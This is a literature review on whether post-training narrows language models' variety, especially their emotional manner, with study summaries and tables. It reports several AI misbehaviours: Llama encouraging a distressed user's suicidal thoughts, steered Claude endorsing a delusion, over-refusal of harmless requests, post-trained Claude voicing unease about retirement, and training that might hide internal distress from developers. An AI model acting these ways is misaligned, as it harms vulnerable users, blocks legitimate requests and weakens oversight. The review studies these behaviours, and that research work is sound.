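Human judgments vary because one person's answers change from one occasion to the next and because people differ from each other. When one model answers one prompt repeatedly, only the first kind of variation is present, because every answer comes from the same distribution. A higher temperature can increase that variation until the total spread looks human, but it cannot create differences between people. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) describes the variation between runs of a model as noise around a single fixed judgment. Researchers who want to simulate a population therefore have to change something between runs, usually the persona.

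*A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* (Ogg, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gave each model run a different identity, such as "Ms. Olson", and asked for ratings of how similar pairs of objects were. GPT-5-mini's average ratings correlated at 0.78 with the average of eight people's, but no model adequately captured the differences between individuals.

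Language models' answers often vary less than people's. In a word-association test, 100 people gave an average of 38.4 different first answers to each word. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) reports averages of 14.5 for a Mistral model, 6.8 for a Llama model and 1.4 for a Qwen model at temperature 1. None reached the human level at any temperature tested. The paper likens Qwen to a single typical person rather than a varied group.

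*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) separates differences between people from differences between one person's repeated answers. It uses an earlier experiment in which people twice chose the color they most associated with each of 199 words. If one person picks yellow for "optimism" both times and another picks blue both times, they differ from each other but each is consistent. The score is the average gap between the two kinds of difference. People scored 15.8, and no model scored close to that, even with a higher temperature or added personas. Unrelated or scrambled sentences at the start of the prompt raised the score more than personas did, which suggests that the personas did not make a model answer like different people.

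A second task asked questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A clustering method then used the answers to estimate the probability that a group held more than one idea of each animal or politician. Among people, the probability was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. Most models scored lower and showed no consistent increase for politicians. The models' answers still varied, since two runs of the same model agreed no more often than two random people did, but the variation did not form distinct points of view.

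### Did preference tuning cause the gap?

Reward models that average over raters could have produced this gap, or it might already have existed in the base models. The studies of GoEmotions, everyday events and feeling thermometers cannot distinguish these explanations, because they did not compare the same model before and after preference tuning.

Murthy and colleagues come closest to testing this question against a human population. They compared five pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, each pair containing one model with preference tuning and one without. The preference-tuned models generally scored lower on both tasks, though a pair based on Google's Gemma was a partial exception. The estimated effect was small. In the animal and politician task, preference tuning lowered the probability of more than one idea by about 8 percentage points.

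The experiment provides little evidence about base models because the only one in it, Llama 2, gave too many invalid answers to include. The remaining comparisons are between models with SFT and models with preference tuning. Llama 2 was also paired with the only model tuned on human preferences, so all the usable pairs tested tuning on preferences from AI systems. The tasks are also only loosely related to emotion. A few of the words, such as "jealousy" and "optimism", name feelings, but picking a color for jealousy differs from deciding whether a message is jealous. The study is thus modest evidence that preference tuning reduces differences between simulated people, and very indirect evidence about emotional judgment.

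*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions, using 59 survey questions about the economy. Each model answered in its own words as a survey respondent, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's options. In all three pairs, the base model's answers were closer to the human distribution. On average, the post-trained models matched that distribution no better than an even spread across the options would, even at a temperature of 1.5. Differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans were about 70% of their real size in the base models and about twice their real size in the post-trained ones. ChatGPT's thermometer answers exaggerated partisanship in a similar way.

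Base models also have limits as simulated respondents. On a measure that ignores the order of the options, they beat an even spread in only 11 of 21 comparisons, so some of their advantage may come from giving more varied answers rather than from reflecting what people think. When the researchers asked the models directly for percentages, the post-trained versions were usually more accurate. Post-training seems to make a model better at describing a population's answers but worse at simulating them.

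Jang and colleagues tested which stage does this by asking successive versions of OLMo 2 to choose answers at random with stated probabilities, such as 70% for one option and 30% for the other. The average error was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR, so SFT and DPO contributed about equally. The researchers also blended the weights of the base and SFT models while keeping the prompt fixed. The error grew with the SFT model's share, and kept growing when they extended the weight change beyond that of the released model. This is strong evidence that post-training itself makes answers more repetitive, though choosing at random is an even less emotional task than naming a color.

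The only stage-by-stage evidence about emotion suggests that the lack of variety begins in pre-training rather than in SFT or preference tuning. *Too Categorical to be Human* also tested six snapshots of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Variety within each emotion was already far below the human level after pre-training, and it stayed low throughout. The separation between emotions changed most during midtraining, a later part of base-model training that uses a lot of reasoning data. SFT and preference tuning hardly affected either measure, but they did concentrate the model's probability on fewer ratings for each question.

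These results fit together if there are two kinds of narrowing. The first comes from post-training, which makes a model more likely to give the same answer each time it is asked the same question. The second, a tendency to treat every case of guilt or anger as typical, seems to come from learning to predict text, at least in Olmo 3, so gentler preference tuning would probably not remove it. It is unclear how much each contributes to the gap on GoEmotions. Researchers could find out by giving the same 2,000 comments to every Olmo 3 snapshot and comparing each one's answers with the annotators' labels.

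## Does training give assistants a narrower emotional manner of their own?

Assistants usually reply to bad news in a warm, steady and orderly way. Post-training could produce this manner by shifting the assistant's average tone, reducing how much its tone varies, or both. Only a loss of variation is mode collapse, but most research on the assistant's own manner measures the average.

### Replies to people in distress

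*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models answer Reddit posts that ask for emotional support. It defined ten tactics, including paraphrasing the person's situation, validating feelings, giving advice, asking questions and disclosing a similar experience. In the first study, people with a psychology background wrote 290 replies to 101 posts, and GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 together wrote 303. Annotators marked where each tactic appeared.

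People and models both used between five and six different tactics per reply, but the models nearly always arranged them in the same way. They may open with "I'm sorry to hear that", then they paraphrase and validate what the person said, and then they alternate between advice or information and shorter passages of reassurance. A reply to "I failed my exam" might be: "Failing after weeks of work is a blow, and it makes sense that you're upset. You could ask for feedback before the resit. You'll get through this." This template fits 83% to 90% of the models' replies and 40% of the human ones.

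The researchers had searched these same replies for a template that fitted well, so some of the match was to be expected. They therefore tested the template on newer versions of the three models, which answered 1,000 posts. This time the human replies were the top-rated Reddit comments of at least 100 words. The template fitted 60% to 83% of the models' replies and 6% of the comments.

Self-disclosure explains part of that gap. It appears in 68% of the Reddit comments, and the template doesn't include it. Few people would want assistants trained to add it, since an assistant has no failed exam of its own to describe. But most human replies in the first study didn't fit the template, even though only 17% included self-disclosure. The models therefore seem to be more uniform for other reasons too.

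This uniformity is in the structure of replies to different posts. Replies that fit the template could still differ in warmth or wording, and the study did not compare repeated replies to the same post. It also included no base models, so it cannot show that post-training created the template.

*HEART* (2026), a benchmark of 300 emotional-support conversations, reports a similar but smaller difference. It sorts replies into 15 counseling strategies and calculates how often people and models use each. The gap between the most and least common strategies was 60 percentage points for people and 71 to 80 for four model families. The benchmark also includes 20 conversations in which the person seeking help is angry or mistrustful. In these, people more often acknowledged the tension or set a boundary, while models tended to repeat the reassurance that had worked elsewhere. Twenty conversations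 are few, but unlike the template, they test whether the manner adapts when warmth fails. Some of the authors work for Hippocratic AI, whose model ranks second, but that gives them no obvious reason to find models repetitive.

Readers tend to like the uniform replies. Raters in the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues gave the models average empathy scores of 4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71 for people. In *HEART*, raters chose a model's reply over a person's in 47% of comparisons and the person's in 36%, with the rest tied. If the raters whose choices shape preference tuning have similar tastes, training would reward the template and a weak KL penalty could make it dominant, though neither study tested this.

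Models' replies are also more positive in tone, on average, than people's. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) used a word-counting program to score support for people who had experienced verbal harassment. The models' replies averaged 77 for positive tone, compared with 27 for mental health professionals and 26 for other people. The difference is about 1.8 standard deviations, but the averages do not show how much the replies varied.

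### The assistant among other characters

A model can write in many voices besides its usual one on request. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped where the usual voice lies among the others. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. For each role, they averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They then looked for the directions along which these averages differed most.

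In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical roles, such as bard and ghost, to professional ones, such as reviewer and consultant. The default assistant was 3% of the way in from the professional end, but it was much closer to the middle on the next nine directions. When the researchers repeated the procedure with personality traits, the main direction ran from "calm", "methodical" and "conscientious" to "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter".

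Much of this arrangement seems to come from pre-training. The base version of Gemma 2 produced nearly identical directions when it processed the same replies. The researchers also "steered" two base models by adding the assistant direction to their activations as they wrote. The models then more often continued "My job is to" with work such as therapy or consulting. In their self-descriptions, Gemma's characters became less outgoing and enthusiastic but also less anxious and impatient. The base model could therefore already produce an even-tempered helper, and post-training may have done more to make that character the default than to create it.

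Each point on the map averages many replies, so the map shows the assistant's average position but not how much its default manner varies. The assistants also differed somewhat from each other. Gemma's assistant was closest to "calm" and "methodical", while Llama's was closer to "patient", "diplomatic" and "supportive".

The default is also less stable in emotional conversations. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, all three models stayed close to the default when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like exchanges. Messages that revealed vulnerability were among those that caused this shift. In one example, Llama eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Studies of single replies may therefore underestimate how much an assistant's manner varies, although this extra variation is undesirable.

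Lu and colleagues tried deliberately narrowing the assistant's manner by preventing activations from moving too far from the assistant end. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a dangerous role. Scores on four ability tests, including one of emotional intelligence, did not fall.

### Base and aligned models under pressure

Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, scoring four traits of "temperament" from 0 to 1.

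| Trait | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity: how much replies change with phrasing or setting | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Compliance: how often the model drops an opinion under pressure | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Sociality: how much attention replies give to the people involved | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Resilience: how well quality holds up under stress | 0.54 | 0.95 |

Sociality barely changed. Resilience rose because of one component, coping with overload and contradictory information. Under overload alone, the score went from 0.17 to 0.94. The other component, resistance to false premises, barely changed, from 1.00 to 0.97.

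The sociality score is a rough measure of warmth. It compares replies to the same request with and without an emotional detail, such as an exhausted team, and counts words like "support", "feel" and "team". Llama's score was also among the lowest of the nine aligned models in the study, whose scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.38. Post-training could have raised sociality in the others, but Jeong tested only one base model and presents the stability of sociality as a hypothesis.

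Of the four traits, only reactivity concerns range. However, the published reactivity scores of all ten models match their scores for differences in reply length, so the drop from 0.56 to 0.16 mainly means that the aligned model's replies varied less in length. A separate keyword score also fell, from 0.35 to 0.11, but neither score measures emotion. The study also could not measure variation between replies to the same prompt, because at a temperature of 0 the model gives only one reply per prompt.

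Post-training does not always make a model steadier. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks such as impossible number puzzles and rejected every answer. A judge model scored the replies from 0 (no sign of frustration) to 10 (incoherent breakdown). More than 70% of eight-turn conversations with Gemma 3 27B reached a score of 5 or more, compared with below 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and one of its worst replies included "I give up. Seriously." and a row of crying emojis.

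Base models do not reliably hold a conversation, so the researchers instead had base and aligned versions of Gemma, Qwen2.5 and OLMo continue the openings of 20 frustrated Gemma replies, which Claude had reworded to remove Gemma's style. The three base models showed broadly similar levels of frustration. Post-training raised the level in Gemma and lowered it in the other two. When given a neutral opening to a puzzle answer, aligned Gemma introduced strong frustration in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for base Gemma and none for aligned Qwen and OLMo.

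A model that almost never sounds frustrated has both a lower average score and a narrower range, because scores close to 0 have little room to vary. Post-training therefore probably narrowed the range of frustration that Qwen and OLMo express. Much of what disappeared was text that no user would want, and the scores do not measure whether warmth or humor also narrowed.

### Changes inside the model

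A calmer reply could come from a late change of wording or from a change in what the model computes before it writes. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for the second kind of change in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character experiences that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed the main patterns found in emotionally neutral text. The result for each emotion is an "emotion vector", a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to that emotion concept.

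These vectors affect what the model does. The researchers had it choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that this does not imply any subjective experience. The vectors also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, so a high value is not specific to the assistant.

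The researchers gave the base and post-trained versions the same neutral and emotionally charged prompts to see what post-training changed. They measured each vector at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins. The values are cosine similarities, averaged over all prompts.

| Emotion | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.014 | 0.027 | +0.040 |
| Reflective | −0.004 | 0.026 | +0.030 |
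| Sad | −0.002 | 0.025 | +0.026 |
| Empathetic | 0.035 | 0.050 | +0.015 |
| Calm | 0.007 | 0.011 | +0.004 |
| Angry | −0.017 | −0.016 | +0.001 |
| Exasperated | −0.011 | −0.030 | −0.020 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.006 | −0.021 | −0.027 |
| Playful | −0.002 | −0.030 | −0.028 |
| Spiteful | −0.006 | −0.036 | −0.030 |

Quiet, inward states rose and high-intensity ones fell, whether pleasant or unpleasant. "Subdued" describes this better than "calm", because the calm vector hardly moved and some tense states, such as "anxious", rose a little. The change is present before the first word of the reply, so it is not only a change in wording.

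It is harder to reconcile with the very positive tone that *Empathy on Demand* measured. The models may differ, or a word count may score a somber reply as positive because it contains words like "support" and "strong".

The paper measures a shift in the average and does not report how much replies vary. Across the emotions, the changes on neutral prompts correlated at 0.90 with those on charged prompts. This is a slight hint that the shift is not a narrowing, because a similar adjustment to both groups would leave the differences between prompts intact. But the correlation compares only the averages of the two groups, so variety within each group could still have fallen. Researchers could check by sampling many replies to each prompt from the model before and after post-training and comparing the variance of each vector.

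The base model is also an imperfect picture of Claude before it learned to be an assistant. When asked how it felt about Anthropic retiring it, the base model described itself as an AI assistant created by Anthropic and said it would accept the decision. It had therefore probably already seen text about such assistants. The post-trained version wrote that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". In this pair, the post-trained reply is gloomier but hardly blander.

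Intense states also remain possible after post-training. In transcripts from Claude's reinforcement learning, the "panicked" vector was active when a computer interface broke, and the "hysterical" vector was active when the model repeatedly recounted words and announced a final answer. Steering can bring out other manners. Claude usually replied with measured skepticism to a user who believed that their paintings predicted the future. Subtracting the "calm" vector produced an erratic demand, partly in capitals, that the user see a psychiatrist. Adding the "loving" vector produced a reply that endorsed the belief, which is one way warmth can become unsafe.

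### Can training remove only the expression?

Soligo and colleagues tried to reduce Gemma's distress with further training. To get calm examples, they added reassurance to the puzzle prompts and kept the replies that scored 0 or 1. SFT on 650 of these replies, mixed with ordinary examples, did not reduce the frustration. A version that used replies from an enthusiastic "teacher" slightly increased it. One possible reason is that SFT made Gemma wordier, which left more room for emotional language. On one set of puzzles, the average reply grew from 447 words to 836 after training on the first set of calm replies, and to 1,074 after training on the teacher's.

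DPO worked much better. It used only 280 pairs, each with a calm and a frustrated reply to the same puzzle, and cut the share of replies scoring 5 or more from 35% to 0.3%. Scores on tests of mathematics, science, reasoning and emotional understanding did not fall. DPO may have succeeded because, unlike SFT, it also trains against the frustrated reply.

The training pairs contained only number puzzles, but frustration also decreased in responses to factual and opinion questions. A small amount of preference data on one subject can therefore change a model's emotional manner on others. If this holds more generally, an assistant could come to console people in a narrower range of ways even if its preference data contains no condolences.

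Retraining did not completely remove the frustrated manner. When the researchers gave the retrained model the beginning of an extremely frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more. This is close to the base model's level and below the original aligned Gemma's.

They also checked whether DPO had changed only what Gemma expressed. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the last ones are closest to the choice of words. Training only the layers from 40 onward had little effect, while training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training all of them. If DPO had merely suppressed emotional wording, training the late layers should have been enough.

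In another test, the researchers measured how strongly the activations in each layer favored about 1,200 emotion words. Both versions of Gemma processed the same 12 frustrated conversations, so differences in the text could not affect the result. Scores for negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above their usual level in the original model and at about 0.5 in the retrained one. This is good evidence that retraining changed more than the model's wording, though the method could miss an internal pattern that does not favor emotion words. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot independently confirm that a "hidden emotion" is absent.

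They worry that the same treatment could stop a more capable model from producing angry or distressed language without removing the internal pattern behind it. That pattern could still affect the model's behavior and would be harder for developers to notice. They therefore recommend preventing the instability during the original post-training instead of correcting it afterward. They also doubt that models should be trained to express almost no emotion, since some frustration may be reasonable when a user rejects every answer.

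## Does safety training in particular reduce variety, and when is that worth it?

Developers sometimes narrow an assistant's manner on purpose to make it safer, as Lu and colleagues did when they kept models close to their usual assistant character. Safety training's share of the ordinary loss of variety is less clear, because most studies compare a base model with a finished assistant, which has also learned to follow instructions, write clearly and please raters. Researchers can't separate these influences by comparing snapshots of Olmo 3 either, because its post-training data mixes safety examples with other kinds.

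A cleaner test would give two copies of a base model the same helpfulness data, add safety data for only one of them, and compare how much their answers to harmless requests vary. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model suited to such a test, a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o. It was trained on data with no refusals or safety-related requests, then trained with a reward model to answer every query. It scored 7% on a test of misaligned answers, because of a few narrow kinds of failure, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. The paper did not measure variety. Hardly anyone would object if safety training removed only answers like these, so the important question is whether it also reduces variety among harmless answers.

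### Varied requests, near-identical refusals

Safety training could reduce variety if its examples are too repetitive. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares three collections of safety examples, each with about 100,000 replies, with 100,000 replies to ordinary requests. The table covers only the replies, not the prompts. It shows the entropy of single tokens and the share of two- and three-token sequences that are distinct.

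| Replies | Entropy (bits) | Distinct pairs | Distinct triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 9.18 | 4.8% | 40.8% |
| WildGuardMix | 11.11 | 15.2% | 54.1% |
| Tülu 3, safety part | 10.05 | 10.3% | 31.2% |
| Tülu 3, ordinary requests | 12.05 | 20.5% | 71.6% |

The ordinary replies have the same entropy as about 4,200 equally common tokens, compared with about 580 for the WildJailbreak replies. The paper reports 9.2 bits and 4.8% as averages for all three safety collections, but those figures are for WildJailbreak alone. The actual averages are about 10.1 bits and 10%, so safety data is typically less repetitive than reported, though still clearly more repetitive than ordinary data.

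The prompts are much more varied. With prompts included, WildGuardMix has slightly higher entropy than the ordinary data (12.30 bits against 12.18). A model in training therefore sees many different requests followed by the same few phrases, such as "I'm sorry, but". Liu and colleagues argue that it learns a shortcut and starts to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, a small aligned Llama model refused "How can I smash my exam next week?" People who are upset often use violent figures of speech, such as "this is killing me", so this error could well be common in emotional conversations.

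The researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in separate runs, each on 100,000 examples with a different share of safety data. They report that the false refusal rate rose from 63% with no safety data to 74% when a tenth of the examples were safety data, 84% at four-tenths and 97% when all the examples were safety data. The rate dipped from 86% to 81% between half and seven-tenths.

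These figures are hard to interpret. A model trained with no safety examples is unlikely to refuse 63% of harmless requests. The paper defines the measure unusually, as "the precision of rejecting benign prompts", and in its main results a higher score on the same test is better. If that were also true here, the rise would be an improvement. The total number of examples was also fixed, so adding safety data left fewer examples of answering ordinary requests.

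Changing the training objective can also reduce false refusals, even when the data stays repetitive. Liu and colleagues added a term to the objective that changes how the model's internal activations vary, without adding any examples. The model's score for handling harmless requests on the same test rose from 0.51 to 0.86, and its scores on four safety tests also rose.

A model that refuses many different harmless requests in the same words has lost variety across prompts. The experiment doesn't show whether its other answers also become more alike, since a model could refuse too often and still console people in as many ways as before.

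### Playing villains

Fiction offers another test, because a story may need a character who behaves in ways that an assistant should not. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked leading models to play 800 characters from published fiction. They chose 200 at each of four moral levels, from moral paragons such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon in *A Song of Ice and Fire*. In each prompt, they told the model that it was an expert actor and gave it a character profile and a scene.

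Another language model looked for lapses in character and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of these ratings, Dₘ is the largest one, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The average was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the fall therefore comes when characters become selfish, not when they become malicious.

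Among the villains, the models did worst with characters described as hypocritical, deceitful or selfish. They often replaced scheming with open aggression. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to talk her way into a rival's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote this as a shouting match with threats, while GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Zhipu, wrote a tense battle of wits. Claude's villains had little cunning but plenty of anger, whereas Li and colleagues found muted anger in Olmo 3's stories.

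Yi and colleagues attribute the pattern to safety training, but their experiment does not isolate it, because they tested no base models and did not vary the safety data. They point out that Claude models, which they describe as highly safety-aligned, rank near the top for general conversation but only 10th to 16th of 18 for villains. However, they did not measure how much safety training any model had received. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 have the two lowest scores for villains. From flawed to egoistic characters, Qwen3-Max's score fell by 0.65 points and Grok 4's by 0.56, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 0.48, close to the average of 0.43.

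Ordinary helpfulness training could also explain the result, since selfishness conflicts with helpfulness at least as much as with safety. Deceit may also be harder to write, because the model has to track both what a character says and what the character wants. The scores for individual traits do not fit a simple moral explanation. Loyal characters among the moral paragons lost more points (3.43) than cruel characters among the villains (3.33).

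Three extra turns of speech add 0.45 points to the score, about as much as the drop between flawed and egoistic characters, so differences in how much characters talk could affect the results. The score also measures how well a model plays one character, not how many kinds of villain it can write. The study is good evidence that current assistants play selfish and deceitful characters less well, but weak evidence about why.

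### Raters who disagree about harm

If safety requires uniformity, training a model on conflicting opinions should make it less safe. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. In their study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five replies on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings of 1,761 replies. The prompts all related to gender, and many of the replies were offensive because an uncensored model wrote them.

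Raters disagreed about 85% of the time, and some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. For example, Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness. About a fifth of the positive ratings for emotional awareness were for replies that were also rated toxic.

The researchers then used DPO to train seven uncensored models on the toxicity ratings, testing five ways of handling disagreement between ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' replies from 0 to 1.

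| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Most common rating | −0.158 |
| One rater chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. This is evidence against the idea that including more people's views must make a model less safe. But each rating became a training example, so keeping them all also gave the model about three times as much data. Training only on unanimous ratings may likewise have done poorly because few replies qualified.

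Averaging did almost as well, and the amount of data cannot explain why, since averaging left one rating per reply, as majority voting did. Averaging lets a minority influence the result, though it does not preserve disagreement. If two people rate a reply 2 for toxicity and one rates it 5, the majority rating is 2 and the average is 3. The gain may therefore come from counting the minority's strong objections rather than from teaching the model that people disagree.

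The experiment also did not measure output diversity. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so each model gave only one reply per prompt. A model trained on everyone's ratings could still give the same cautious answer every time. The result shows that varied feedback can improve safety, but it does not show whether varied answers are safe.

Ali and colleagues also found no conflict between reducing toxicity and responding well to emotion. Training on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, and training on emotional-awareness ratings raised it by 0.083. The difference between these two gains was not statistically significant. Training on emotional-awareness ratings also reduced toxicity by about 0.15.

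Other emotional training data can make a model less safe. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) fine-tuned four models on different sets of conversations and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60% | 37% | 94% |
| Ordinary empathetic conversations | 75% | 88% | 59% | 90% |
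| Conversations with less agreeable users | 36% | 43% | 34% | 51% |

The less agreeable persona belongs to the users in the training conversations, not to the assistant. In a second experiment, pairing such users with warm, de-escalating replies made all four models safer and warmer than before fine-tuning. Rewriting only the users' messages improved safety but not warmth. The combined method also did better than ordinary warmth training on mental-health conversations. Cheung and Yang did not test whether the warm replies varied.

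### The case for uniform answers

The strongest reason to want uniform responses is that refusals protect people only if they are reliable. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, a user who asks ten times has about a 10% chance of getting an answer, and one who asks a hundred times has a 63% chance. Random sampling also makes safety harder to measure. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested 150 fine-tuned versions of two models and found that sampling and temperature both affected the safety results.

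Rare harmful replies are also hard to find in testing. If a model gives a harmful reply to some prompt once in 10,000 samples, a tester needs about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A service that receives the prompt a million times would send a harmful reply about 100 times. If the model always gives the same reply, the tester needs to check only one sample.

Uniform answers can also be more informative. Casper and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is 90% sure the answer to a question is yes. The assistant should answer "probably" every time rather than "yes" nine times and "no" once. Similarly, if users ask about a worrying text from a friend and the assistant is unsure whether it hints at suicide, it should tell every user that it might, instead of alarming most of them and reassuring the rest.

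*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) suggests that mode collapse might itself be desirable for safety. The argument compares the two directions of KL divergence. Pre-training mainly penalizes a model for giving low probability to things people say, which is KL(human ‖ model). It does much less to stop the model from saying things no person would. If human approval roughly measures what people would say, RLHF works in the other direction, KL(model ‖ human), and penalizes those inhuman outputs heavily.

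Suppose people use ten condolences equally often. Model A always gives the same one of the ten. In 95% of its replies, Model B uses all ten equally often, but the other 5% are things no person would say. Model C matches people exactly.

| Model | KL(human ‖ model) | KL(model ‖ human) |
|---|---|---|
| A: one human condolence | infinite | 3.3 bits |
| B: all ten, plus 5% inhuman replies | 0.07 bits | infinite |
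| C: all ten, nothing else | 0 | 0 |

By the RLHF-like measure, A is far better than B, but C is better still. The argument therefore supports removing inhuman replies, and it supports removing nine of the ten condolences only if training cannot do one without the other. Hubinger and colleagues make the suggestion tentatively, and they have in mind models that predict what people, such as safety researchers, would write. An assistant has a different job, and removing inhuman replies would still leave many dangerous ones that people do say.

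Uniformity helps only if the model settles on a good answer. If 1% of a varied model's replies to each of 1,000 prompts are harmful, a collapsed model could have the same average by always giving a harmful reply to ten of the prompts and never to the others. Its faults would be easier to find and fix. Until they were fixed, though, anyone who sent one of those ten prompts would get a harmful reply every time, and other assistants might well give a similar one. Comparing repeated replies would also give no warning that the model might be wrong, because the replies would agree.

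### Homogenization as a safety problem

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that the loss of variety should itself be a central concern in AI safety. According to the paper, models first amplify the patterns that dominate their training data, and post-training then pushes them toward what developers consider safe, which has side effects on much else. The immediate harm falls on people whose lives are rare in that data. When Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse, it usually wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. Even when the story began with a nurse "and his partner", the model sometimes made the nurse female anyway.

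Each narrowed story or piece of advice matters little on its own, but people may gradually lose the ability to imagine alternatives if they hear the same few from every assistant. Rios-Sialer connects this long-term concern to "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence over their own culture and institutions. The argument may be especially strong for emotional tasks, since people partly learn what grief or jealousy can be like from how others describe it.

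This position paper's experiment shows a strong default in one finished model. It does not show that safety training caused the default or that such defaults lead to catastrophe. One of the supporting arguments also conflates rare situations with rare responses. Rios-Sialer notes that rare cases can be the most important ones, as with unusual road conditions for a self-driving car. But the car needs to respond correctly to those conditions, which doesn't require rare responses to ordinary ones. Similarly, an assistant should recognize an unusual kind of distress, which requires different replies to different prompts, but it could do this even if it always gave the same reply to the same prompt.

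A developer who gives up variety for predictable behavior may lose that predictability when someone later fine-tunes the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, training GPT-4o on incorrect answers made it broadly misaligned to a similar degree whether or not it had received safety training.

### Which part of an answer should vary?

Both sides can be right about different requests, or about different parts of the same reply. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) divides the purposes of an answer into four "normative contexts". Variation is usually a fault when the aim is factual accuracy or safety, but too little of it is usually the problem when the aim is to give users useful and engaging ideas or to represent different groups fairly. A question about managing severe chronic pain involves several of these aims, so an assistant should be consistent about drug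 interactions and dangerous doses but offer a range of treatments.

Dhingra also writes that researchers widely attribute the loss of creative variety to post-training driven by safety goals, but the evidence is weaker than this implies. In one of the cited studies, Kirk and colleagues found their clear loss of variety after training on preferences between summaries, not on safety data. Dhingra's framework is more useful for deciding what should vary than for explaining why it stopped varying, and Dhingra acknowledges that it does not resolve conflicts between aims.

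*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) defines eight kinds of request by what a user would count as a meaningful difference between two replies.

| Kind of request | Example | What may vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
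| Random choice | A roll of an imaginary die | The result |
| Problem with one solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method |
| Open problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Creative elements, such as tone or plot |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | The view or perspective |

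Jain and colleagues tested their definitions with 22 people, who judged whether 105 pairs of GPT-4o's replies were meaningfully different. Half the people used the definitions and half used their own judgment, and the two groups' majority votes correlated at 0.90. Language models using the definitions also matched people's unguided judgments better than embedding distance did, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 compared with 0.78. The definitions therefore seem close to what people already consider a meaningful difference, although the study tested only 15 pairs for each kind of request.

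Jain and colleagues also argue that the apparent trade-off between variety and quality may come from measuring both in the same way for every task. Their eight task types do not include requests that could involve danger. A message from someone in distress would probably count as a request for advice, where different views are welcome, but some parts of the reply should not vary.

### A reply to someone who is grieving

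Suppose a user writes, "My brother died in March. I don't see the point of anything now." The assistant cannot tell whether this is ordinary grief or a sign of suicidal thoughts. Combining the two frameworks gives a different rule for each part of the reply.

| Part of the reply | How it should behave across repeated replies |
|---|---|
| A direct question about whether the user is safe | Always present |
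| Crisis information | Always present and correct for the user's country |
| Encouragement of self-harm | Never present |
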